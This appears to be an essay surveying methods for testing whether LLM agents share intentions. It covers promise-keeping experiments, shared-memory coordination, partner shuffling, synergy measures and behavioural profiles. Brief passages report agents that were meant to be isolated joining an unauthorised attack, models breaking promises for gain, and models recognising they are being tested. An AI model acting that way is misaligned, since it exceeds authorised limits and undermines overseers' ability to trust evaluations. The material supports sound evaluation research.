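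GPT-6.1 Sol did distinguish between people when the message was ambiguous. If a colleague only hinted that the booking was unnecessary, the model checked with Alice in 92% of runs, but it usually acted on a plain instruction without checking. This looks more like obedience to whoever speaks clearly than commitment to Alice. One objection is that the assistant serves the whole team and that in some offices any colleague may cancel a booking. Wei and colleagues partly accept this for managers, since they exclude a manager's direct and implied cancellations from most scores when there is no policy.

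The written policy made the larger models check with Alice much more often. The share of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly on the strictest measure rose from 50% to 81%. The policy did not stop smaller models from acting after Alice had cancelled. They needed a record of whether the promise was still open. A record showing only whom the assistant had promised made Gemma-4-12B act on cancelled promises more often, in 74% of runs instead of 53%. Adding the cancellation by Alice or her delegate to the record reduced the rate to 32%.

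The researchers then let five of the models keep their own record of promises. Without the policy, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to cancel. GPT-6 Luna's strict accuracy reached 83% with both the record and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone. A team's shared record should therefore show whether an agreement is still open and, if not, who closed it.

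An evaluator testing for commitment can't simply copy the policy, because an agent that has been told who may release it will pass by following the rule. The researchers also wrote the assistant's promise in advance, so the models were continuing from words they had not produced. In a test of a joint goal, the agents should reach their own agreement. An outside agent can then tell the analyst to stop in some episodes and claim in others that the writer no longer wants the tables. In the remaining episodes, the writer releases the analyst directly. An analyst that treats the agreement as binding should carry on after the outsider's instruction and ask the writer about the claim, but it can stop once the writer releases it.

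### Broken promises

Agents sometimes break promises they could have kept. Tang and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 by Jerick Shi and others in which models in strategic settings broke public promises when they benefited from doing so. They also cite work by Kwan Soo Shin in which models agreed to follow instructions about how to work and violated them in the same turn. The strategic settings are closest to the test with the better-paid task, because the agent can gain by defecting. But a player there may have made a promise only to influence the other players, without any joint goal.

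The dropped promises in the chat experiment are harder to interpret. Without a policy, models dropped between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled. Some of these failures came from a request to post an announcement that did not include the text, and several models sensibly asked for it. Forgetting probably explains much of the rest for Llama-3.1-8B. In the researchers' statistical model of the episodes in which somebody tried to change the request, Llama's odds of dropping a promise were about 15 times higher after a wait of twenty steps than after one step.

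To distinguish forgetting from defection, an evaluator can copy the agent, with its context, at the moment it should have acted and ask the copy what the agent had promised and to whom. If the copy doesn't mention the promise, the agent probably lost track of it. If the copy answers correctly and the agent had the means to act, the agent probably didn't forget. However, the question itself may prompt the copy to search its context for a promise, so some agents that seem to have defected will only have forgotten.

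## Ruling out coordination without a shared intention

Agents can complete a joint task by using each other's work without any information that a partner exists. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) created this situation with groups of four agents, which they call worlds. Two agents in each world each received half of one calculation. The other two received short arithmetic problems that they could solve alone.

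In one world, an agent had to find C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report C_A times C_B. Its partner had to find C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report the same product. Each agent could work out its own sum, 34 for C_B and 39 for C_A, but needed the other's sum to get the answer, 1326. Their instructions did not mention any other agents.

The instructions described a store attached to the agent's workspace for saving intermediate results, but all four agents used the same store. Each agent began by listing the entries and found none, then saved its own result. When the two partners listed the entries again, they found each other's halves, read them and submitted 1326.

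The researchers tested nine models. The table shows in how many worlds each event occurred, leaving out worlds that technical faults had spoiled.

| Model | A partner saved something | An agent read another's entry | Both partners answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
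| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A second researcher rebuilt the software from a written protocol and found much the same pattern with the original prompts. The main exceptions were GPT-5.4 mini, whose agents read another agent's entry in only 7 of 28 worlds, and GPT-5.4, which could not be assessed because it produced too many invalid replies.

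The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. After a listing showed an agent somebody else's entry, an agent went on to read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 worlds in the original software and 280 of 286 in the rebuilt version. These counts include no worlds from models that saved nothing, so the researchers also ran worlds with both halves already in the store. Gemini 3.7 Flash then succeeded in all 50 worlds and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48 of 50. These models could evidently use a partner's result but rarely saved one for a partner.

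An agent can also read another agent's entry by accident. When the second researcher used new wording, agents running on GPT-5 nano read others' entries in 17 of 50 worlds, mostly because they had chosen the same generic names, such as "calc" and "temp", and overwritten each other's notes. Only 2 worlds remain after excluding reads of names that the reader had already used. An evaluator should therefore log who wrote each entry and which names each agent has used.

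### Why the reads do not establish an intention

Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that agents used each other's results, but not that they intended to coordinate. One of their reasons is that agents saved their results about equally often whether the store was shared or private. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 worlds with either kind of store. This is weak evidence about intention because the agents could not tell which kind of store they had. An agent keeping notes for itself would save equally often in both conditions, but so would an agent that suspected it had readers.

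The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 partners that read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party, such as "another worker", and none of the 100 running on GPT-6 Astra did. Twenty of those 21 did so before seeing anyone else's entry, so they must have got the idea from the task. Recorded reasoning can omit things that influenced a model, but most agents seem to have treated C_A as a value to look up rather than as a colleague's contribution.

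Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts require partners to be somewhat open with each other, which agents cannot be if they have no information about a partner. Searle's we-intention could exist without a partner, but the experiment provides no evidence of such an intention. To find out whether agents ever save results for others, an evaluator could tell some agents that another agent can read the store and tell the rest that nobody else can. If the first group saved more, that would suggest that they write for readers, though they might do so out of general helpfulness rather than a shared intention.

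In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a much larger case. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack. The agents had information about one another, so they could have formed a shared intention. But each may have used the others only to complete its own assignment, so even coordination on this scale does not establish that they shared an intention.

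### Removing instructions and shared memory

The first control is to remove the instruction to cooperate, which tests whether the agents cooperate only because they were told to. The evaluator also has to look for less obvious instructions. The agents in the shared-memory experiment had no instruction to cooperate, but their prompt told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed that clause, GPT-6 Astra's agents read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 worlds, down from 50 of 50, in both versions of the software.

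The logs show why. Every partner listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty. With the clause, 99 of 100 partners in the original software looked again after the other had saved something, and all 99 read it. Without the clause, none looked again, and the number of worlds in which at least one partner saved something fell from 50 to 28. For GPT-5.4 mini, removing the clause reduced the number of worlds with reads from 33 to 11 but left saving almost unchanged.

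If agents stop coordinating when the evaluator removes a sentence from their instructions, they may have been obeying that sentence, or they may no longer notice their partner's work without it. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can show the analyst agent an updated list of shared files on every turn, both with and without the sentence. Any remaining difference in coordination cannot be due to the analyst not noticing its partner's files.

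The second control removes the shared store to check for parallel individual goals, because agents that succeed without sharing anything may each have succeeded alone. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested two versions. In one, they deleted the store from the instructions, so agents could only submit an answer. In the other, they gave each agent a store that looked the same but that no other agent could see.

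The private store is the better control because nothing changes from the agent's point of view except that its partner's entries never appear. With private stores, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 49 of 50 worlds to none in the original software and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuilt version. The agents kept looking, and on average they used the private store more often than they had used the shared one. The shared store was therefore necessary for their success, as expected in a task where neither partner has all the numbers.

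In the water report example, the evaluator would also have to make the messages private, for instance by not delivering them. If the tables and the text still fit together, the agents didn't need to exchange anything to produce a coherent report. If they no longer fit, the exchange mattered, but the analyst may have used the writer's messages only to complete its own tables.

### Changing who is on the team

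The third control replaces copies of one model with different models. It addresses a form of the learned routine in which two copies make compatible choices because training gave them the same habits. In the shared-memory experiment, all the agents in a world ran on the same model, so the results cannot show how much these shared habits mattered. The paper on that experiment cites work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves in simple games but poorly with other models.

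Names are an example of such a choice. In the original software, 396 of 615 reads of another agent's entry used a name from the task, such as C_A. If the task had not supplied these names, two copies of the same model might still have chosen the same name, but two different models might have labelled the same number "digit_sum" and "first_factor".

Copies may also be good at what Nick Chater and other psychologists call virtual bargaining. People who cannot communicate work out what they would agree to if they could, and act as if they had agreed to it. Suppose the analyst and the writer must save their work in the same folder but cannot exchange messages. If each considers which folder name they would agree on, both may choose "water_report". Two copies are likely to imagine the same agreement. A partner who acts on an imagined agreement might come to regard it as binding, but it is not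 a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because the partners have not expressed anything to each other.

To test the effect of similarity, the evaluator needs all four combinations of two models: A as analyst with A as writer, B with B, A with B, and B with A. Without them, poor results from mixed pairs might only mean that one model is bad at one of the roles. For example, a mixed pair of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably fail the shared-memory experiment because the Gemini agent would find its partner's half but save nothing for its partner to find. That failure would be unrelated to how similarly the two models think.

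The fourth control compares the team with a single agent that has the same computing budget. If the analyst and the writer together use 200,000 tokens, the single agent gets 200,000 tokens, all the files and both parts of the task. If it writes an equally good report, the quality of the team's report is no evidence of a partnership. The rival explanation is again parallel individual goals, with each agent doing its own part of a task that somebody split in two.

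This control applies only to arguments that infer a shared intention from a team's success. Two people can carry a table together even if either could have carried it alone. Conversely, a team of agents may outperform a single agent because two context windows hold more text than one, whatever the agents intend.

### Shuffling partners

The final control shuffles partners across episodes. It measures how much coordination the task itself produces, so it addresses both parallel individual goals and learned routines as explanations. For example, an analyst that works through the districts in alphabetical order will appear coordinated with any writer that does the same, even one it has never exchanged a message with.

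1. Run many episodes of the same task and record what each partner does at every turn.
2. Decide what counts as complementary. For example, a pair might count if the analyst finishes each table before the writer reaches the paragraph that needs it.
3. Calculate the share of real pairs whose actions are complementary.
4. Match each analyst's log with a writer's log from a different episode, keeping each agent's actions in their original order, and calculate the share again.
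5. Repeat the matching, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how much the share varies by chance.

Suppose that 62% of the real pairs are complementary, while the shuffled sets average 55%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The real share is 7 points above that average, or 3.5 standard deviations. If the shuffled shares are roughly normally distributed, chance would produce a share this high about once in 4,300 sets. If none of the 1,000 shuffled sets reaches 62%, the evaluator can report a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

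Most of the apparent coordination in this example comes from the task. Agents that never interacted complement each other 55% of the time, and real partners do so 62% of the time, a gain of only 7 points out of a possible 45.

The excess shows that the partners' actions depend on each other, but not what the partners intended. Two strangers who sidestep each other in a doorway would pass this test, because each one's steps fit the other's better than they fit those of a person in another doorway. An analyst that uses the writer as a social tool would also pass, because it adjusts its work to that particular writer.

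Partners' behaviour may be correlated even when neither influences the other. For example, a slow archive may delay both agents in some episodes, making their logs match better than logs shuffled between episodes. To control for this, the evaluator should shuffle logs only between episodes with the same files, delays and instructions.

A lack of excess would not rule out a shared intention either. Suppose every pair openly agrees to take the districts in alphabetical order and does so. Any analyst's order will match any writer's, so the shuffled pairs will do as well as the real ones. The same is true if all the agents arrive at this order by virtual bargaining. Comparing real pairs with shuffled ones cancels out whatever all the pairs have in common, including an agreement that all of them made.

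### When a group behaves like one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when it is useful to model a group as a single agent with a goal. A group qualifies if treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including how that behaviour changes when somebody intervenes. They do not examine what the members believe or intend, so meeting this criterion does not show that the members share an intention.

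Their method has five steps:

1. Describe the individual agents in a causal model. The model has variables for what happens, such as an action or a reward, and a mechanism for each variable, meaning the rule that produces it. An agent's mechanism is its policy for choosing actions.
2. Define agency. A mechanism counts as an agent with utility U if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it is the policy that gives the highest expected U. Game theorists call this a best response. Any policy maximises a utility that never varies, so to exclude trivial cases the behaviour must also change in at least one situation.
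3. Build a simpler model in which the group makes a single decision, and specify how outcomes and interventions in the detailed model translate into it.
4. Check that the two models agree. Let V be the outcomes in the detailed model and V* those in the simpler one, let τ translate outcomes and ω translate interventions. For every intervention y that has a translation, the models must satisfy P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y)). In words, intervening and then simplifying must give the same probabilities as simplifying and then intervening.
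5. Check whether the group's decision in the simpler model is that of an agent, and find its utility.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a standard design in machine learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions with high predictions, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Suppose action A brings a reward 30% of the time and action B 80%. The critic learns these rates and the actor chooses B. If an experimenter raises A's rate to 90%, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. Although neither part aims at the reward itself, together they respond as a single agent pursuing the reward would.

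Agreement between the models can also be a matter of degree. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median vote, the model's error was 88.6% smaller than that of a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. The voting rule can therefore determine whether a country behaves like an agent.

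The same examples show that a team can pass this test without a shared intention. Each simulated citizen voted according to her own preferences, and none needed to share an intention with the others. The actor and the critic also passed, although they had different aims. Likewise, an editor could get the analyst and the writer to behave like one agent that wants a good report by giving them well-designed separate jobs.

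Passing isn't necessary either. In another example from the paper, two agents have exactly the same utility. Each chooses 0 or 1, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | Partner chooses 0 | Partner chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. But two partners who have both chosen 0 can stay there, because neither gains by switching alone. The models therefore predict different behaviour, since the pair has two stable outcomes and the single agent has only one.

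Agents can have a common utility without sharing an intention, but it is easy to add one. Suppose 0 and 1 are two ways of formatting the tables, with 0 the worse, and the analyst and the writer have openly agreed to produce the report together in format 0. They share an intention on both Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts, but they do not behave like a single best-responding agent because they are stuck with the worse format.

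The result also depends on what counts as rational. If each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair passes. Virtual bargaining leads to the same choice, since 1 is clearly what the two would agree on.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to LLM agents but have not tested it on them. An evaluator could try a simple version by telling only the analyst that the user now cares most about the third district. If both agents then prioritise that district, they have responded as a single agent trying to produce a useful report would. The evaluator would still have to find out why the writer also prioritised it.

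### Information that only the group carries

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures coordination by how well agents' actions predict what happens next. The measure is based on mutual information, I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

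Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two agents' actions, X₁ and X₂, provide about an outcome Y. Some is redundant, because either action provides it. Some is unique to one of the actions. The rest is synergistic, because it is available only from both actions together:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

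The data give three quantities, I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) and I(X₁, X₂; Y), but there are four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts, and they disagree about how. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and Y is whether the results differ. One result alone provides no information about Y, but both together determine it. The redundant and unique parts are zero, so the synergistic part is 1 bit. Now suppose both agents always make the same choice, and Y is that choice. Each action alone provides 1 bit about Y, and both together provide the same 1 bit, so all of the information is redundant and none is synergistic.

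Riedl used a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 123, the total is too low when everyone guesses 12 (120) and too high when everyone guesses 13 (130). The agents can reach 123 only if their guesses differ, for example if three guess 13 and seven guess 12.

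Each of the three conditions had 200 groups, all running on GPT-4.1, an older model. The first prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range of possible guesses. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement the group.

Three measures take the agents' guesses in one round and ask what they predict about the next:

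- Emergence capacity is the synergistic information that two agents' guesses provide about their next two guesses. Riedl takes the median over all pairs.
- The practical criterion compares the group with its members. If V is the difference between the group's total and the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess, the score is I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁). It is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the sum of what the individual guesses predict.
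- The triplet measure is the information that three agents' guesses provide about the group's next error. Riedl also calculates how much of this the best pair among them already provides.

The practical criterion subtracts the information from each guess separately, so it counts redundant information repeatedly. Suppose the group's error provides 0.5 bits about its next error, and each of the ten guesses provides the same 0.1 bits. The score is 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5, although the agents are closely aligned. A group can therefore have synergy even when its score is negative.

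Riedl shuffled the data within each group to estimate what chance would produce. Exchanging guesses between agents within a round breaks the link between an agent and its habits. Reordering rounds in short blocks disrupts how the agents adjust to one another over time. Neither shuffle gives an agent partners from another group, so they test something somewhat different from the shuffle of analysts and writers.

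Both emergence measures were above chance overall. On the practical criterion, however, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling the groups. With a finer division of the guesses and a stricter baseline of agents that simply halved the range, emergence capacity was significant only in the groups told to think about others.

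Those groups were also the only ones whose triplets clearly predicted the group's next error, though pairs accounted for nearly all of that predictive power. This suggests that the agents became better aligned, but they were instructed to complement the group, and following that instruction could explain the result. The groups' success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

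Synergy is not sufficient for a shared intention. Riedl cautions that it is a structural property, which also arises in simple learning systems and in the spread of contagion. The two agents tossing coins produce a full bit of synergy without any contact. The measures that compare successive rounds are harder to pass, because coin tosses do not predict later ones, but agents that merely react to the same feedback may still pass them.

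Agents can share an intention without each contributing different information. Riedl and Rosas point out that copied or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. Suppose the analyst and the writer agree to check the finished report together, and both mark every error. Each is doing its part of the agreement, but the second set of marks adds no information to the first. They would fail a test that requires non-redundant information, as would two singers in unison.

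## Judging what a pass or a failure shows

An analyst agent might call back a writer it doesn't need, learn little about the writer's role, and notify the writer before leaving for a better-rewarded task. Averaging these results could give the same score to agents that cooperate for quite different reasons.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, illustrate the problem with two customer service agents that get the same satisfaction ratings. One asks questions and works out a solution, while the other refunds every customer immediately. A tester can tell them apart by varying the difficulty of the complaints, because the agent that always refunds will respond to all of them the same way.

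They also state the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of an agent with policy π, and φ(π) the property that the tester wants to know about. The score does not identify the property if two agents can have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B). A behavioural test B should give different results whenever the property differs:

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

No single test of shared intention does this, because each leaves at least one rival explanation open.

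### A profile instead of a score

A profile reports each result separately. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) take this approach to moral competence. Instead of comparing verdicts, they assess five separate dimensions, such as identifying the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when information is missing. In a profile for shared intention, each entry should compare behaviour in two conditions, because a raw rate of helping or messaging has too many possible explanations.

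The table shows part of an invented profile, with 200 independent episodes in each condition. The margin is again 10 percentage points. An effect counts as present if its whole 95% interval lies above the margin, as negligible if it passes the equivalence test, and as undecided otherwise.

| Contrast | Rates | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls back a partner it does not need, compared with sending similar messages when nobody has stopped | 58% and 12% | 46 points (38 to 54) | Present |
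| Helps its partner, compared with an acquaintance | 62% and 57% | 5 points (−5 to 15) | Undecided |
| Notifies the writer before leaving, with an agreement compared with separate jobs | 71% and 34% | 37 points (28 to 46) | Present |
| Stays after the writer refuses to release it, compared with after the writer consents | 16% and 12% | 4 points (−3 to 11) | Negligible |

The average difference of 23 points doesn't describe any of the agent's behaviours. The separate entries show that an agreement makes the agent much more likely to notify its partner, but that the partner's refusal hardly ever keeps it from leaving. This fits Cohen and Levesque's joint persistent goal better than Gilbert's joint commitment. The evaluator should report that it is still unknown whether the agent favours its partner when it gives help, and not count this as a failure.

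The evaluator has to fix these rules before the run because a profile offers many chances for a false finding. Suppose an agent has none of the tendencies being tested, and the evaluator calculates twelve independent contrasts and counts any whose 95% interval excludes zero. The chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The evaluator should therefore name the one or two contrasts that will decide the main question, the margin for each, the number of episodes and the grounds for excluding an episode. It also helps to write down which result would favour each rival explanation. Otherwise, an evaluator who hoped to find a shared intention could count both staying and leaving politely as signs of one.

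The next table lists some patterns and the strongest conclusion that each supports.

| Pattern | The most it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's actions fit together better than those of shuffled pairs, with no other effect | Social coordination | A shared intention that no test brought out |
| Re-engages the partner only when it needs the partner | The agent uses the partner for its own goal | A shared intention that rests on mutual need, which Bratman allows |
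| Helps partners and strangers alike | General helpfulness | A commitment that the high rate of helping hides |
| Helps partners and acquaintances alike, but strangers less | Familiarity affects helping | A commitment that shows only when leaving is tempting |
| Cooperates only when its instructions mention cooperation | Obedience | The instruction led the agents to form a shared intention |
| Learns the partner's role, but leaves silently once its own part is done | Attention to the partner's work | A joint goal that the agent lost track of |
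| Notifies the partner, then leaves whatever the partner replies | A joint persistent goal | A learned routine for taking leave |
| Stays when the partner refuses to release it, and ignores releases by outsiders | The behaviour that Gilbert's account predicts | A learned rule about who may cancel a promise |
| Shows all the expected contrasts across tasks, wordings and partners | The subject's side of a shared intention, defined by its functions | Whether the subject has an intention in any stronger sense |

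Even the last pattern is evidence about only one agent if its partner follows a script. To conclude that a pair shares an intention, the evaluator needs similar results from both agents.

### When a failure misleads

A team may fail because its members lack the skill to work together. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, most of them from 2025, on six-by-six mazes whose shortest routes averaged 7 to 9 steps. Each model first worked alone, either with the whole maze or with two maps that each hid about half of the cells. Then two copies of the model worked together, each with one of the partial maps. They had to agree on every move, could make only one move at a time, and had up to 50 turns. They could write their messages in any format.

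The main score is the share of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents end *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops 2 steps short on an 8-step route scores 0.75.

Half of the models solved nearly every maze alone when they could see all of it. About a third did significantly worse when they worked alone with two partial maps. Nearly all did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The table shows some of the results for these pairs.

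| Model | Average score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The gap is not inevitable, since GPT-5 hardly had one on mazes of this size. Some of it may come from the set-up. An agent working alone planned its whole route and could revise it before submitting, whereas a pair carried out each move as soon as both agreed. A single agent that had to move one step at a time would be a better baseline.

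The transcripts show why a low score is poor evidence against a shared intention. In one exchange between two Grok 3 agents, one gave the row first and the other gave the column first, so they were describing different cells. The mismatch was easy to miss because the start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), look the same in both notations. The agents still behaved much as partners would. They shared their maps and trusted each other's information over their own, and one apologised for a bad suggestion.

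A better opening message can raise a pair's score. When GPT-4.1 mini worked with o3, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In another experiment, o3 wrote only the first message and a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then took over. Scores rose substantially, although o3 had seen only its own partial map and could not have planned the whole route. Its message mainly established how the agents would refer to the cells.

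The scoring can also go wrong. Some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents split up to explore the maze. Davidson and colleagues' software could not follow two routes and gave these pairs lower scores, although the researchers accept that the instructions may have allowed splitting up. It might indicate that the agents had no joint goal, or it might be a sensible division of labour. To tell which, an evaluator would have to check whether the agents reported their discoveries to each other.

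The following checks can help to separate a lack of skill from a lack of shared intention:

1. Have the subject do both parts alone, as in the interruption test, but under the same limits on its moves and with the same divided information.
2. Settle the notation and file formats before the pair starts. If the pair then succeeds, its earlier failures probably came from misunderstanding.
3. Ask a copy of the subject directly for the act that the test is meant to elicit, such as a message that would get the writer working again. An agent that cannot write one on request cannot show its commitment that way.
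4. Record attempts separately from successes.

If the subject passes these checks, notices that the writer has stopped, and has time to help, but still leaves without a message in most episodes, that is fairly good evidence that it had no joint goal in that task. It does not show that the model never forms one. Cherep and colleagues draw the same lesson from research on animals, where failure to detect a capacity has often been due to the testing method.

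### When a pass misleads

Language models learn from text that contains many accounts of people working together, and probably many published reports on toddlers, chimpanzees and interrupted games. A model could therefore give the right response by imitating what a good partner does in those texts. Researchers who study moral competence face a similar difficulty, which Haas and others call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

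Disguising the task makes it harder for an agent to match the test to a known experiment. The water report already looks quite different from a game with a toy, but a partner that announces "I can't carry on" still draws attention to the crucial event. Kilov and colleagues similarly criticise moral tests for presenting ready-made scenarios with the morally relevant features highlighted. In a disguised version, the writer's stop could be one entry in a work log, between a file rename and a routine backup. The evaluator should run both versions, because an agent that fails only the disguised one may simply have missed the entry.

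Stock responses, such as the polite reminder, are less useful in an unfamiliar role than in a well-known one like writer or analyst. The evaluator could invent a task in which an agent can get a stalled partner working again by releasing one of its own tokens, but not by sending messages. The instructions would explain this rule once, at the start. An agent that keeps writing "Just checking in!" is probably following a routine, whereas one that releases a token has at least adapted its help to the situation.

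The subject may also recognise that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a rubric that a language model uses to score transcripts for signs of this. A score of 1 means no sign, and scores of 4 or more count as awareness. Mentioning the word "test" is not enough for a high score unless the subject connects the situation with being evaluated. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the rubric would miss this. The evaluator can therefore also tell a random half of the subjects that they are in a test of teamwork. If this makes them much more cooperative, recognition is a serious threat to the results from the other half. If it makes no difference, the threat is smaller, although subjects may have recognised the test without being told.

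Rewording the prompts shows whether a result depends on particular phrases. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompts for a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. When p is zero, contributing helps nobody, but four of the five models still contributed. The table shows an agent's average contribution in ten games with copies of itself when p is zero.

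| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, with the agent's own payoff as its stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach its target. Removing this wording made little difference, but stating a goal in the prompt greatly changed the behaviour of three models. They may have treated reaching the target as their task when the prompt gave them no other. Contributions at zero risk are therefore a sign of default behaviour or obedience to the prompt, neither of which requires concern for the other players.

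Passing with several wordings is necessary but not enough to show a shared intention, because an agent with a fixed habit of cooperating would also pass. An agent with a shared intention should also change its behaviour when the point of the activity changes. In the water report example, the evaluator can add episodes in which the user cancels the report and both agents are notified. An analyst that still urges the writer to finish either has a habit of cooperating or has overlooked the notice. The notice should remain visible to rule out the second possibility. Huynh and colleagues did not display the pool's running total, so Grok 4.20 may have kept paying after the outcome was settled only because it added up wrongly.

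### Comparing what agents say and do

An agent may describe teamwork well and not act on it. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which of two strategies would earn more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. When playing, the models still paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. A player who strongly dislikes risk could reasonably do this, so the mismatch does not prove that the answers had no influence on play.

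*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models overwhelmingly justified their answers to moral dilemmas in the language of the highest stages of moral development. In some of the models, the stated justifications did not match the chosen actions. The paper suggests pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action. A test of teamwork can use the same idea. Suppose that every message to the writer restarts its slow search of the archive, and that the analyst has been told this. An offer of help would sound cooperative but delay the report, so the analyst would cooperate better by staying silent.

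The evaluator can also test an agent's stated reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges individual steps in a model's moral arguments, on the assumption that an imitation of reasoning should fail there. If an analyst says it is staying because the writer depends on its tables, the evaluator can ask a copy what it would do if the writer had another source. A third copy then continues from the same point and learns that the writer does have one. Leaving should be the right response in some of the situations, because otherwise an agent that always says it will stay, and always stays, would appear perfectly consistent.

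### The dispute over "genuine" intentions

An agent that passes all these checks will still not convince everyone that it intends anything. Some sceptics argue that a system trained on human text will produce the signs of intention whether or not it has one. Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus intercepts the messages between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus can keep up a conversation, but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Murray Shanahan and others describe a chatbot's dialogue as role-play, which lets people discuss what it does without taking its words as expressions of an inner self.

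Other sceptics think that such systems have no intentions to share. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) outlines two arguments that lead to this conclusion. Manuel Velasquez, writing about corporations, holds that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that we speak of other things as if they had them. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, hold that an agent must maintain its own boundary and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude on these grounds that current language models are not agents.

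On the opposing view, an intention is a state defined by what it does in planning and action. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following Bratman, and Cohen and Levesque, lists several of its functions. An intention rules out conflicting intentions, sets the agent the problem of how to achieve it, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts succeed. Christian List's similar definition of an agent, which Fourie also discusses, requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List applies this definition to firms and nation states as well as people.

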